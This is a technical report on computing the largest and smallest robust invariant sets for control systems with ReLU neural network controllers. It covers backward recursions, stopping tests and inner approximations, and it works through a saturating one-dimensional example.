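# Largest and smallest robust invariant sets for systems with neural network controllers

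## The closed loop, its disturbances and robust invariance

A robust invariant set is a region of states that a controlled system never leaves once inside, as long as disturbances stay within known limits. Engineers use such sets to prove that a machine will respect its safety limits for as long as it runs. Control theory developed the idea mainly for simple controllers with explicit formulas. Neural networks now serve as controllers in aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop*. A trained network has no formula that a person can inspect for safety. The two invariant sets that matter most are the largest one among the safe states and the smallest one, within which disturbances keep the system moving.

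### The model

The plant is the physical system being controlled. Its state x is a list of n numbers, such as the position and velocity of a cart. At each time step, the controller computes a command u = N(x), where N is the neural network, and the plant moves to a new state that depends on x and u. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write this new state as P(x, u). The network's weights are fixed after training, so the new state depends only on x and can be written as a single map from states to states, f(x) = P(x, N(x)).

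Real plants do not follow their models exactly. A gust of wind or an error in the estimated mass shifts the next state a little, and the model collects all such effects in a disturbance w:

x+ = f(x) + w, with w in W.

This is the closed loop, where x+ is the next state. The disturbance w lies in a bounded set W, and nothing else about it is known. It has no assumed probability distribution, and successive disturbances may all point in the worst direction. The constraint set X contains the safe states.

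The disturbance w can also include the bounded error from replacing a nonlinear plant with a simpler approximation, as in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2025). A guarantee for the simplified loop then also holds for the original plant, but W must be larger to include this error.

### Why a finite number of steps does not settle safety

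Simulation tests a controller by running the closed loop from a finite number of starting states and disturbance sequences. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) classifies it as a form of falsification, a search for violations. Any violation it finds is real, but finding none does not rule violations out, because infinitely many starting states and disturbance sequences remain untested.

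Reachability analysis removes this gap by computing whole sets of states. From a set of starting states, it finds or encloses every state the loop can reach after one step, two steps, and so on. Most current tools stop at a fixed horizon. Akinwande and colleagues, for instance, make the number of steps T part of the definition of the system, and their safety condition covers only steps 0 to T, so a loop that satisfies it may still become unsafe at step T + 1.

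Continuing until the answer is clear does not work in general. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every plant and every ReLU network, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. (A ReLU network uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) in its neurons.) Their proof builds a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number counters. Its instructions can increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another program line if it is zero. The machine's state consists of three numbers, the current program line and the two counters. The network takes these numbers as input and outputs their values after one instruction, and the plant only stores the output as the new state. The loop reaches the target set exactly when the program halts, and the halting problem for such machines is undecidable. Six hidden layers with integer weights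 are enough for this construction, and a variant with more inputs and outputs needs only one hidden layer.

The theorem concerns a method that would work for all loops, and its construction lets the counters grow without limit. A particular loop may still have an easy proof of safety. For a broad class of plants, a step-by-step search will eventually find a bad state if the loop can reach one, but if the loop is safe, the search may run for ever. A proof of safety therefore needs a finite object that covers all future steps at once, and an invariant set can serve as that object.

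### Robust positive invariance

A set S is robust positively invariant, or RPI, if

f(S) + W ⊆ S.

Here f(S) is the image of S, the set of all f(x) with x in S, and adding W means adding every possible disturbance to every point of the image. The condition covers only one step, but because the next state is also in S, it applies again at every later step. If S also lies inside X, every trajectory that starts in S is therefore safe for all time.

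Definitions differ on whether an RPI set S must lie in X. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, require both that the image of S lies in S and that S lies in X. Teichrib and Schulze Darup require only that the one-step reachable set of S lies in S. This report uses the second definition from here on, so an RPI set may contain unsafe states unless it is stated to lie in X.

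Kerrigan (2000) states in *Robust constraint satisfaction* that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if its initial state lies in an invariant set. In principle, then, searching only for invariant sets excludes no safe initial state. For a fixed closed loop, the "only if" direction has a short proof. If no disturbance sequence ever leads from a starting state out of X, then the set containing that state and every state that some disturbance sequence can reach from it lies in X. This set is RPI because any next state of a member is also a member. However, the set may have a complicated shape, and there is no guarantee that a computer can find it.

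### Two neighbouring notions

Positive invariance is defined for a fixed controller, whereas controlled invariance requires only that, for every state in S, some admissible command keeps the next state in S. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) use this second definition in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, where the neural network is part of the plant model and the command is still to be chosen. If there are disturbances, the command chosen at each state must keep the next state in S for every possible disturbance, because the controller acts before the disturbance is known.

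A set can be controlled invariant without being RPI for the installed network. Let the plant be x+ = 1.5x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and let S = [−0.15, 0.15]. The command u = −1.5x cancels the state and leaves x+ = w, which lies in S, so S is controlled invariant. If the installed network instead computes u = −x, the loop becomes x+ = 0.5x + w, and the disturbance w = 0.1 takes x = 0.15 to 0.175, outside S. So S is not RPI for this controller. However, an RPI set is always controlled invariant if the network's commands are admissible, because the network supplies the command that controlled invariance requires.

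Trodden (2016), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, makes the same distinction between a fixed control law and one that the computation still has to find. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, depart from this terminology by calling a set "control-invariant" although their network is fixed. Their condition requires positive invariance without disturbances and network commands that stay within the input limits.

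An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Invariance does not imply convergence. For example, the undisturbed loop x+ = −x keeps [−1, 1] invariant, but every state except zero alternates between x and −x forever. Karg and Lucia therefore prove constraint satisfaction and convergence separately. For constraint satisfaction, they check that one step maps a set into itself. For convergence, they also need the network to act near the equilibrium as a linear feedback with no constant term that makes deviations shrink to zero, and they need every trajectory to reach that neighbourhood in a finite number of steps. In their case study, a plant with two states and a network of ten hidden neurons, the trained controller produced almost the same trajectories as a version with an adjusted last layer, but only the adjusted version reached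 the equilibrium.

A persistent disturbance usually prevents the state from converging to a single point, so one can expect at most convergence to a small set around the equilibrium.

### Polytopes and four set operations

Computing with invariant sets requires a way to store them and a few operations on them. They are usually stored as polytopes, which are bounded regions with finitely many flat faces, such as a cut gemstone or an interval on the line. A polytope is the set of all x with p_i·x ≤ q_i for a finite list of directions p_i and numbers q_i, one pair for each face. If the set need not be bounded, it is called a polyhedron.

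The Minkowski sum S + W is the set of all points s + w with s in S and w in W. If S is a square and W is a disc centred at the origin, S + W is the area the disc covers as its centre moves over every point of the square. This area is a larger square with rounded corners.

The Pontryagin difference S ⊖ W is the set of points z for which z + W lies in S. With the same sheet and coin, it consists of the positions of the coin's centre at which no part of the coin hangs over the edge. These positions form a smaller square with sharp corners. If the coin is wider than the sheet, the difference is empty. Adding W back with a Minkowski sum does not always recover S. In this example, (S ⊖ W) + W is smaller than S because a coin whose centre stays in the smaller square never covers the four corners of the sheet.

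The support function h(S, y) is the largest value of y·x over all x in S. To picture it, lay a ruler at right angles to the direction y and slide it in that direction across S until it is about to lose contact. For y of length one, the support function is the position of the ruler at that moment. It turns set operations into arithmetic, because the support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two support functions. To shrink a polytope by W, it is enough to move each face inwards, replacing q_i by q_i − h(W, p_i). For linear loops Trodden writes the invariance condition itself in this way, as one inequality for each face:

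h(f(S), p_i) + h(W, p_i) ≤ q_i.

The preimage f⁻¹(S) is the set of all states x with f(x) in S. The map f need not be invertible, so several states may map to the same point. If f is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant, f(x) = Cx + d, then the preimage of the polytope above is the polyhedron of all x with p_i·Cx ≤ q_i − p_i·d for every i.

With these operations, the RPI condition has three equivalent forms: f(S) + W ⊆ S, f(S) ⊆ S ⊖ W, and S ⊆ f⁻¹(S ⊖ W). The first two are useful when images are easier to compute, and the third when preimages are.

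### Why a ReLU loop is piecewise affine

A neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs that value. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on.

Take a network with one hidden layer, N(x) = V₂ ReLU(V₁x + c₁) + c₂, and fix an activation pattern. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For all states with this pattern, ReLU(V₁x + c₁) equals D(V₁x + c₁), and therefore

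N(x) = V₂DV₁x + V₂Dc₁ + c₂.

This is one affine map. The states that share the pattern form a polyhedron, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality, which requires its weighted sum to be at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if the neuron is off.

Within a region where the first layer's pattern is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are affine in x, so its neurons divide the region by further flat cuts. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) extends this to networks of any depth and gives, for each pattern, an explicit list of inequalities and the matrix and constant of the affine map. At the border between two regions, a neuron's weighted sum is zero, so it outputs zero whether we count it as on or off. The neighbouring maps therefore agree there, and the network is continuous. It is also piecewise affine, meaning that it equals an affine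 map on each of finitely many polyhedral regions. N neurons allow up to 2^N patterns, but many of these have contradictory inequalities and so occur at no state.

The plant comes next. If it is linear, x+ = Ax + Bu + w, and the network equals K_i x + k_i on region i, then substitution gives

f(x) = (A + BK_i)x + Bk_i on region i.

With a linear plant, the closed loop has the same regions as the network. Teichrib and Schulze Darup treat the more general case of a piecewise affine plant, whose pieces depend on both state and command. Substituting u = K_i x + k_i into the inequalities that define a plant piece gives inequalities in x alone. These divide the network's regions into smaller polyhedra, each with one affine map. The closed loop is therefore still piecewise affine, although a plant with jumps may make it discontinuous. The disturbance is added afterwards and does not change the pieces.

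This argument requires only that the activation function be piecewise affine, as ReLU is. Teichrib and Schulze Darup use maxout neurons, which output the largest of several weighted sums and include ReLU as a special case. A network of smooth tanh neurons is not piecewise affine.

Physical limits on the command fit in as well. A motor has a maximum torque, so a command beyond it has to be clipped to the limit. Karg and Lucia show that two extra ReLU layers can do the clipping inside the network while leaving every admissible command unchanged. With limits u_min and u_max, a raw command v becomes

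max(0, u_max − u_min − max(0, u_max − v)) + u_min.

### The saturating example

Clipping is also the only nonlinearity in a one-dimensional loop that is small enough to work out by hand and will serve as a test case throughout. Its plant is the one from the calculation above, x+ = 1.5x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. Left alone, this plant multiplies any deviation from zero by 1.5 at every step. The controller has two ReLU neurons:

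u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

The safe states are X = [−3, 3] unless stated otherwise. The two neurons switch at x = −1 and x = 1, which leaves three regions:

| States | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | Command u | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | off | off | 1 | 1.5x + 1 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | off | 1 − (x + 1) = −x | 0.5x |
| x ≥ 1 | on | on | 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1 | 1.5x − 1 |

The command is therefore −x with x clipped to [−1, 1]. The fourth pattern, with only the neuron ReLU(x − 1) on, cannot occur because x would have to be both below −1 and above 1. The formulas for neighbouring pieces agree at the borders, giving 0.5 at x = 1 and −0.5 at x = −1.

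In the middle region, the controller halves the deviation at each step. Outside it, the command stays at its maximum magnitude of 1, while the plant's own growth increases with x.

The interval [−1, 1] is an RPI set. On this interval f(x) = 0.5x, so the image is [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding W = [−0.1, 0.1] gives [−0.6, 0.6], which lies inside [−1, 1]. Since the interval also lies in X, every trajectory that starts in it is safe forever.

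The constraint set [−3, 3] is not RPI, because from x = 3 the state moves to 3.5 + w, which is at least 3.4 for every allowed disturbance. The interval [−2, 2] is positively invariant for w = 0 but is not RPI. Since f increases everywhere, with f(−2) = −2 and f(2) = 2, the undisturbed loop maps the interval exactly onto itself. However, a disturbance of 0.1 at x = 2 moves the state to 2.1, outside the interval.

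The example also shows how finite checks can miss violations. Without disturbances, a trajectory from x = 1.9 passes through 1.85 and 1.775 and settles at zero. With w = 0.1 at every step, it goes through 1.95, 2.025 and 2.1375, reaches about 2.94 at step 6 and leaves X at step 7, so an exact reachability analysis over six steps would find no violation. From x = 1.81, the earliest possible exit is at step 12. Random simulation is also unreliable from 1.81, because leaving X takes a long series of disturbances close to 0.1. If each disturbance is an independent uniform draw from W, fewer than one run in ten thousand ever leaves X.

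## The largest safe invariant set and the backward recursion

A closed loop usually has many RPI sets inside its constraint set X. In the saturating example, [−1, 1] is one of them. Another is [−0.2, 1.8], because f maps it onto [−0.1, 1.7] and adding W = [−0.1, 0.1] gives [−0.2, 1.8] again. The loop is symmetric about the origin, so [−1.8, 0.2] is RPI too. Every state in these intervals is a starting state that is safe for ever, but none of the intervals contains all such states.

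### The union of all safe invariant sets

The maximal RPI set M is the union of all RPI subsets of X. M is RPI because any x in M belongs to some RPI set S inside X, so every possible next state f(x) + w lies in S and therefore in M. M lies in X because every set in the union does, and it contains every RPI subset of X by construction. The proof uses no property of f, so M exists whether the closed loop is linear, has a ReLU controller or is discontinuous.

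In the saturating example, the union of [−0.2, 1.8] and [−1.8, 0.2] is [−1.8, 1.8]. The recursion below shows that this interval is M.

Unions are also useful when M is too hard to compute. The sign of a barrier function marks out a safe set, which depends on a design parameter α. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) certifies the union of the sets obtained for several values of α. This union is at least as large as the best single set and needs no further optimisation.

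Kerrigan showed that a state is safe forever if and only if it lies in some RPI subset of X. M therefore consists of exactly the states from which no disturbance sequence can drive the system out of X.

M may be empty, since the empty set satisfies the RPI condition trivially. Suppose the disturbances in the saturating example reach 0.6 instead of 0.1. A constant w = 0.6 then raises every state in X by at least 0.1 per step. Every trajectory under this disturbance leaves X within 61 steps, so no state stays safe forever and M is empty.

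### A fixed point of the robust predecessor

The definition of M gives no way to compute it, because nobody can list all RPI subsets of X. The robust predecessor provides one. For a target set S, let

Pre(S) = {x in X : f(x) + W ⊆ S} = X ∩ f⁻¹(S ⊖ W).

Pre(S) is the set of safe states from which every possible next state lies in S. A subset S of X is robust positively invariant (RPI) exactly when S ⊆ Pre(S). Pre is monotone, meaning that S₁ ⊆ S₂ implies Pre(S₁) ⊆ Pre(S₂).

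Pre preserves order, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem it has a greatest fixed point among the subsets of X. This fixed point is M, the union of all S with S ⊆ Pre(S). Wang and Axehill use the theorem for linear loops, but this part of their argument needs only that Pre preserves order, which is true for every loop.

We can also prove directly that M is the largest fixed point of Pre. Since M is RPI, M ⊆ Pre(M). Every state in Pre(M) moves into M, and hence into Pre(M), so Pre(M) is an RPI subset of X and lies in M, the largest such set. Therefore M = Pre(M). Any other fixed point S satisfies S ⊆ Pre(S), so it is RPI and lies in M.

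The word "greatest" matters because there can be several fixed points. In the saturating example, [−0.2, 0.2], [−0.2, 1.8] and [−1.8, 1.8] each equal their own predecessor. So a computation that ends at a fixed point may not have found M.

### Shrinking from the constraint set

Starting from X leads to the greatest fixed point. The backward recursion is

X_0 = X, X_{k+1} = Pre(X_k).

The first step removes the states from which some disturbance leads out of X in one time step. The second removes those from which some disturbance leads to a state that the first step removed. By induction, X_k contains exactly the states from which every disturbance sequence keeps the trajectory in X at times 0, 1, …, k. In the saturating example, x = 1.9 belongs to X_6 but not to X_7, which matches the earlier calculation in which its worst trajectory left X at step 7.

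X_1 lies in X_0, and applying Pre to both sides repeatedly gives X_{k+1} ⊆ X_k for all k, so the sets never grow. Applying Pre repeatedly to M ⊆ X gives M ⊆ X_k for all k. The intersection X_∞ of all the iterates therefore contains M.

To show that X_∞ is no larger than M, Wang and Axehill use the fact that Pre preserves intersections. All next states from x lie in every one of a collection of sets exactly when they all lie in the intersection. Therefore

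Pre(X_∞) = Pre(X_0) ∩ Pre(X_1) ∩ … = X_1 ∩ X_2 ∩ … = X_∞.

So X_∞ is a fixed point. Since M is the greatest one, X_∞ = M.

This step is simpler when the network is fixed than when the command is still to be chosen. With a free command, a state may need one command to enter the first set and a different one to enter the second. The predecessor then may not preserve intersections, so the proof needs extra assumptions.

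Wang and Axehill allow the recursion to start from any set P that contains M and satisfies Pre(P) ⊆ P, not just from X. In the saturating example without disturbances, states above 2 or below −2 move outwards and eventually leave X, so M lies in [−2, 2]. Since Pre([−2, 2]) is about [−1.93, 1.93], the recursion can start from [−2, 2]. Starting from X, it takes five steps to get inside [−2, 2].

### Three forms of the recursion

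Wang and Axehill prove that the three common forms below produce the same sequence of sets, and they give an exact stopping test for each. The set X̄_{k+1} = f⁻¹(X_k ⊖ W) consists of all states, inside or outside X, whose possible next states all lie in X_k. The set Y_k consists of all states from which every disturbance sequence leads to a point of X at time k, even if the trajectory is outside X at earlier times.

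| Form | Next set | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | X_{k+1} = X̄_{k+1} ∩ X | X_k ⊆ X̄_{k+1} |
| Self-restricted | X_{k+1} = X̄_{k+1} ∩ X_k | X_k ⊆ X̄_{k+1} |
| Incremental | X_{k+1} = X_k ∩ Y_{k+1} | X_k ⊆ Y_{k+1} |

The first two forms agree because the sets shrink, so intersecting with X_k removes nothing that the standard form keeps. The incremental form agrees because being safe up to time k + 1 means being safe up to time k and lying in X at time k + 1.

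Both tests are equivalent to X_k ⊆ X_{k+1}. If this holds, the two sets are equal, so X_k is a fixed point. Since M is the greatest fixed point and every iterate contains M, X_k = M. Conversely, if some X_k equals M, both tests pass at that k. These arguments do not require linearity.

The difference between Y_k and X_k shows up when a trajectory can leave X and come back. Consider the loop

x+ = 3.9 − 2 min(|x|, 1) + w, |w| ≤ 0.1, X = [−3, 3].

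A network with four ReLU neurons can produce this map, because min(|x|, 1) equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1). From x = 0, the next state lies between 3.8 and 4, outside X, and the one after that lies between 1.8 and 2, back inside X. So zero belongs to Y_2, although it is unsafe. The first iterate X_1 is [−3, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 3]. Every initial state on the line leads to a state in X after two steps, so Y_2 is the whole line. The incremental test therefore passes at k = 1, and M = X_1.

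For a linear loop x+ = Cx + w, the incremental form has an explicit formula. If p·x ≤ q is one face of X, the corresponding condition at time k is

p·Cᵏx ≤ q − [h(W, p) + h(W, Cᵀp) + … + h(W, (Cᵀ)ᵏ⁻¹p)],

where Cᵀ is the transpose of C. The effects of the initial state and of the separate disturbances simply add up. In a ReLU loop, a disturbance can push the state into a region with a different affine map, so its later effect depends on where the state was. The definition of Y_k still works, with Y_{k+1} = f⁻¹(Y_k ⊖ W), but the single sum does not.

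The three forms can differ greatly in how many inequalities they store. Suppose X has m faces, C is a single fixed matrix, and redundant inequalities are kept. At step k, the standard and incremental forms store (k + 1)m inequalities, while the self-restricted form stores 2ᵏm because it copies the whole current list at each step.

Wang and Axehill also timed the recursion on a two-state loop whose matrix could vary between two known extremes. It took six steps. The standard and incremental forms each ended with 508 inequalities and the self-restricted form with 2,916, but only 20 were necessary. Removing redundant inequalities at every step cut the time of the standard form from 2.66 to 0.44 seconds and that of the self-restricted form from 22.05 to 0.43 seconds. The incremental form slowed from 4.05 to 5.32 seconds, because a shorter description of X_k does not reduce the work of building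 Y_{k+1}.

Without disturbances, one can also avoid writing explicit formulas for the sets. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (Raković and Villanueva, 2017) does this for polynomial loops, where such formulas quickly become unmanageable because the polynomial degrees grow exponentially with k. It represents X_k by the conditions "fʲ(x) lies in X" for j = 0, …, k, where fʲ means f applied j times. Checking whether a state lies in X_k then takes a simulation of k steps. The stopping test remains hard because it concerns all states in X_k and requires solving an optimisation problem for each constraint.

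### What continuity and linearity add

So far f could be any map. If X is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, and f is continuous, then M is closed too. If states x_j in M converge to x, then for every w the next states f(x_j) + w lie in M and converge to f(x) + w. Adding all such limits to M therefore gives another RPI subset of X. Since M is the largest such subset, it already contains these limits. Wang and Axehill prove this for linear loops, and the proof carries over unchanged to continuous ReLU loops.

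If f has a jump, M may not be closed. Suppose f sends every state below 1 to 0 and every other state to 5, with X = [−3, 3] and |w| ≤ 0.1. Then M = [−3, 1), which does not include its right endpoint. A polytope includes its faces, so it cannot represent this set exactly.

Continuity also ensures that an empty M can be identified after finitely many steps of the recursion. If X is closed and bounded, so are all the iterates, and a shrinking sequence of nonempty, closed and bounded sets always has a common point. So if M is empty, some X_k must be empty. In the saturating example with |w| ≤ 0.6, this happens at X_9.

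When M is not empty, the iterates approach M as a whole, not just point by point. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) cites a 1972 result by Bertsekas that any open set containing M also contains all iterates from some step on. The Hausdorff distance between X_k and M, which is the smallest amount by which one must thicken each set so that it covers the other, therefore tends to zero. For a continuous closed loop and a closed, bounded X, Bertsekas's result again follows from the common-point property. If every iterate had a part outside the open set, these parts would have a common point, which would belong to M and so contradict the assumption that the open set contains M.

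Convexity, by contrast, requires linearity. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In a linear loop, under the same disturbance, every point on the segment between x and y moves to a point on the segment between their next states. If X is convex, adding all segments between points of M therefore gives another RPI subset of X. Since M is the largest such subset, it already contains these segments and is convex.

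In a ReLU loop, this relation holds for two states in the same region but can fail if they are in different regions. The preimage of a polytope is a union of polytopes, one for each region, and may have gaps. In the loop with min(|x|, 1) above, −1 and 1 are safe forever, but their midpoint 0 leaves X at once. Software for a neural loop must therefore be able to store M as a list of polytopes, even if X is a box.

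In a linear loop, doubling both X and W doubles M, as Wang and Axehill show. This rule also fails in the saturating example, where doubling both, to X = [−6, 6] and |w| ≤ 0.2, shrinks M from [−1.8, 1.8] to [−1.6, 1.6]. The controller's maximum command stays the same, so less of it is left after offsetting the larger disturbances.

### The saturating example from outside

The map in the saturating example increases everywhere and satisfies f(−x) = −f(x). Every iterate is therefore an interval [−r_k, r_k], and it is enough to follow its right end. A state x ≥ 1 belongs to the next iterate if its worst next state is at most r_k:

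1.5x − 1 + 0.1 ≤ r_k.

The new half-width is therefore r_{k+1} = (2/3)(r_k + 0.9). The value 1.8 solves r = (2/3)(r + 0.9), and each step reduces the distance from 1.8 by a factor of 2/3. Starting from r_0 = 3, we get

r_k = 1.8 + 1.2(2/3)ᵏ.

The first values are 3, 2.6, 2.333 and 2.156. The intersection of all the intervals is M = [−1.8, 1.8]. At x = 1.8, the undisturbed next state is 1.7, and the worst disturbance brings it back to 1.8. The recursion never reaches M in a finite number of steps, because the gap between the k-th value and 1.8 is 1.2(2/3)ᵏ, which is never zero.

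No other controller with the same limits could protect a larger set for this plant than the two-neuron network does. If x is above 1.8, even the strongest command, u = −1, gives a worst next state of 1.5x − 0.9, which is larger than x. Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, analyze the same plant with a freely chosen command and general limits. Their formula for the maximal controlled invariant set also gives [−1.8, 1.8] for the numbers used here.

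### Why stopping early gives no guarantee

A program has to stop at some k. If the stopping test has not passed by then, X_k contains M but is not RPI. Raković and Fiacchini (2008) point out in *Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set or “Encircling the Square”* that this applies to every iterate before the last. If X_k were RPI, it would satisfy X_k ⊆ Pre(X_k) = X_{k+1}, and the test would have passed.

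The saturating example shows how a truncated set fails. After ten steps, the half-width is r_10 ≈ 1.821, only about 0.021 more than the true value. But from x = r_10, the disturbance w = 0.1 moves the state through r_9, r_8, and so on to r_0 = 3, and the state leaves X at step 11. A small error in the set therefore does not keep the eventual violation small. Janak and Açıkmeşe (2019) note in *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* that, in the undisturbed case, an iterate obtained by stopping after t steps guarantees safety only for the next t steps.

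A truncated iterate X_k still shows that every state outside it is unsafe, because from any such state some disturbance sequence leads out of X within k steps. In the example, ten steps are enough to rule out every state beyond ±1.821.

Rungger and Tabuada change the recursion for linear plants whose command is still to be chosen. They require each next state to lie inside the target set with a margin of ρ, and they stop when X_k extends at most ρ beyond X_{k+1}. This happens after finitely many steps, and X_{k+1} is then robust controlled invariant.

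With ρ = 0.5, the same change in the saturating example gives half-widths of 3, 2.267 and 1.778. The last step removes less than 0.5, so the recursion stops. All next states from [−1.778, 1.778] lie at least 0.5 inside [−2.267, 2.267], so they lie inside [−1.778, 1.778], which is therefore RPI. If the margin is too large, the recursion may leave only the empty set, as it does at the first step with ρ = 3.

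This last inference is valid for intervals and other convex sets. But the iterates of a neural loop can have gaps, so a point well inside the larger set may fall into a gap of the smaller one. For such a loop, it is safer to check the RPI condition directly on the final set.

For nonlinear plants with a free command, *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) also describes a recursion from outside that always ends. The recursion replaces each predecessor set with a slightly smaller approximation, and the final set is controlled invariant. This final set is empty only if no controlled invariant set tolerates a specified extra margin.

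### Growing from a known RPI set

The recursion can also run from the inside, starting from a known RPI subset G_0 of X, called the seed, and setting G_{k+1} = Pre(G_k). Because the seed is RPI, G_0 ⊆ Pre(G_0) = G_1. Every state in G_1 moves into G_0, and hence into G_1, so G_1 is also RPI. The same argument applies at every later step, so every G_k is an RPI subset of X and is contained in G_{k+1}.

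A user can therefore stop at any time and keep the latest set, so Liu and Ozay call this an anytime algorithm. They call the run from the seed "inside-out" and the run from X "outside-in". *On the Approximation of Invariant Sets for Constrained LDT Systems* describes an earlier algorithm for linear systems that also produces an invariant inner approximation at each iteration. For a neural controller, one way to find a seed is to use the mixed-integer programs of Teichrib and Schulze Darup.

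In the saturating example, [−1, 1] can serve as the seed. The formula for the next half-width is the same as before, but it now starts from 1, so the half-widths are 1.8 − 0.8(2/3)ᵏ. The runs from X and from the seed enclose the right end of M between them:

| Step k | Half-width from X | Half-width from the seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.600 | 1.267 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2.333 | 1.444 | 0.889 |
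| 5 | 1.958 | 1.695 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 1.821 | 1.786 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 1.8004 | 1.7998 | 0.0006 |

After ten steps, every state up to 1.786 in magnitude is certainly safe and every state beyond 1.821 is certainly unsafe. Only two strips, each about 0.035 wide, remain undecided. This holds even if neither run reaches M exactly, and we don't need to know M in advance.

The union of the growing sets is the open interval (−1.8, 1.8). It excludes ±1.8 because the worst disturbance holds a state at either point forever. Liu and Ozay find the same in their version of the example, where the growing sets together cover only the interior of the maximal set.

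The growing run also tolerates errors better than the shrinking one. If a program finds only part of Pre(G_k), the states in that part are still safe and move into G_k, so joining that part to G_k gives another RPI set. In a neural loop, where Pre(G_k) may consist of very many polytopes, a program can therefore drop some of them and still get an RPI set, though a smaller one. Serry and Liu (2024) make a related point for loops without disturbances in *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*. Every trajectory that starts in a subset of a safe region of attraction is safe and converges, even if the subset is not invariant.

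### States that growth cannot reach

Growing a set from a seed can miss safe states. G_k contains exactly the states from which every disturbance sequence leads into the seed after k steps without leaving X. A state can remain safe forever without meeting this condition for any k.

For general nonlinear loops without disturbances, Serry and Liu prove that the union of the growing sets is the set of states that reach the seed while staying in X. If the seed is a safe region of attraction around an equilibrium, the union is the safe domain of attraction, the set of all states that converge to the equilibrium without leaving X. The union excludes safe states that settle elsewhere or never settle. For linear systems that switch between modes, Grieder, Raković and colleagues, in *Invariant Sets for Switched Discrete Time Systems Subject to Bounded Disturbances*, compute for its own sake the set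 of states that can be robustly steered into a target.

The result of the backward recursion can depend on the seed. In the saturating example, the recursion does not enlarge the RPI seed [−0.2, 0.2]. From x = 0.3, the constant disturbance w = 0.1 gives 0.25, 0.225, 0.2125 and so on, approaching 0.2 but never reaching it. The slightly larger seed [−0.21, 0.21] grows to half-widths of 0.22, 0.24, 0.28 and so on, approaching 1.8. If the seed is [−0.2, 1], only the right end moves.

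Raković and Fiacchini give a linear example in two dimensions. The first coordinate halves at each step and receives a disturbance of up to 1 in either direction. The second shrinks by a factor β between 0 and 1 and receives no disturbance. X is the square with both coordinates between −3 and 3, and the whole square is RPI. But the horizontal segment through its centre is also a fixed point of the predecessor. A state off the segment approaches it but never reaches it, so the backward recursion never grows if it starts from the segment.

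Their remedy is a seed that the loop maps strictly into its own interior. For a linear loop x+ = Cx + w, they take a convex set S with the origin in its interior and require CS + W ⊆ θS for some θ < 1. They also assume that W is convex and contains the origin. If a ≥ 1, then

C(aS) + W ⊆ a(CS + W) ⊆ aθS.

Going back one step therefore enlarges the set by a factor of at least 1/θ, except where the boundary of X limits it. Let γS be the largest scaled copy of S that fits inside X, and γ̄S the smallest one that contains X. If the recursion starts from γS, it reaches M after at most k steps, where k is the smallest whole number with θ⁻ᵏγ ≥ γ̄. An engineer can compute this bound before running the recursion.

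Raković and Fiacchini also give a sequence that takes less computation. At step k, the intersection of θ⁻ᵏγS with X_k is RPI, even though X_k alone usually is not. If S is an ellipsoid and X a polytope, each set in the sequence is an ellipsoid truncated by hyperplanes. They tested both sequences on two-dimensional loops that rotate the state and scale it by 0.9 or 0.95 at each step. In both cases, the sets reached M in finitely many steps.

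The scaling argument fails once a neural controller saturates. In the saturating example, the seed [−1, 1] satisfies the condition with θ = 0.6, since its next states lie in [−0.6, 0.6]. If the loop were linear everywhere, each step would enlarge the seed by a factor of at least 5/3, and three steps would fill [−3, 3]. The actual first step reaches only 1.267, because beyond x = 1 the plant grows faster than the controller can correct.

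Liu and Ozay prove a more general result for linear plants with a free command and convex constraint and disturbance sets. If the seed is convex, closed and bounded, and some later iterate contains it in its interior, the growing sets converge to the maximal set exponentially in Hausdorff distance. A linear program can check this condition when all the sets are polytopes. The proof uses convex combinations of states from the seed and the maximal set, which does not work in general for a piecewise affine loop.

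Two ReLU neurons are enough for a counterexample. Let

x+ = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1 + w, |w| ≤ 0.1, X = [−3, 3].

The map doubles x and clips the result to [−1, 1], so the whole of X is RPI and M = X. The seed [0.5, 1.5] is also RPI, because all its next states lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The first step of the recursion enlarges it to [0.3, 3], which contains the seed in its interior, so the condition of Liu and Ozay holds. But the left end then decreases through 0.2 and 0.15 towards a limit of 0.1. Negative states with large magnitude settle near −1 and never enter the seed. More than half of M therefore stays outside the computed sets, however many steps the recursion runs.

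A second seed, [−1.5, −0.5], adds the states in [−3, −0.1). The union of both runs still leaves out [−0.1, 0.1]. These states are safe, but suitable disturbances can hold the state near zero forever, so no number of steps guarantees that it reaches either seed.

### Upper and lower approximations together

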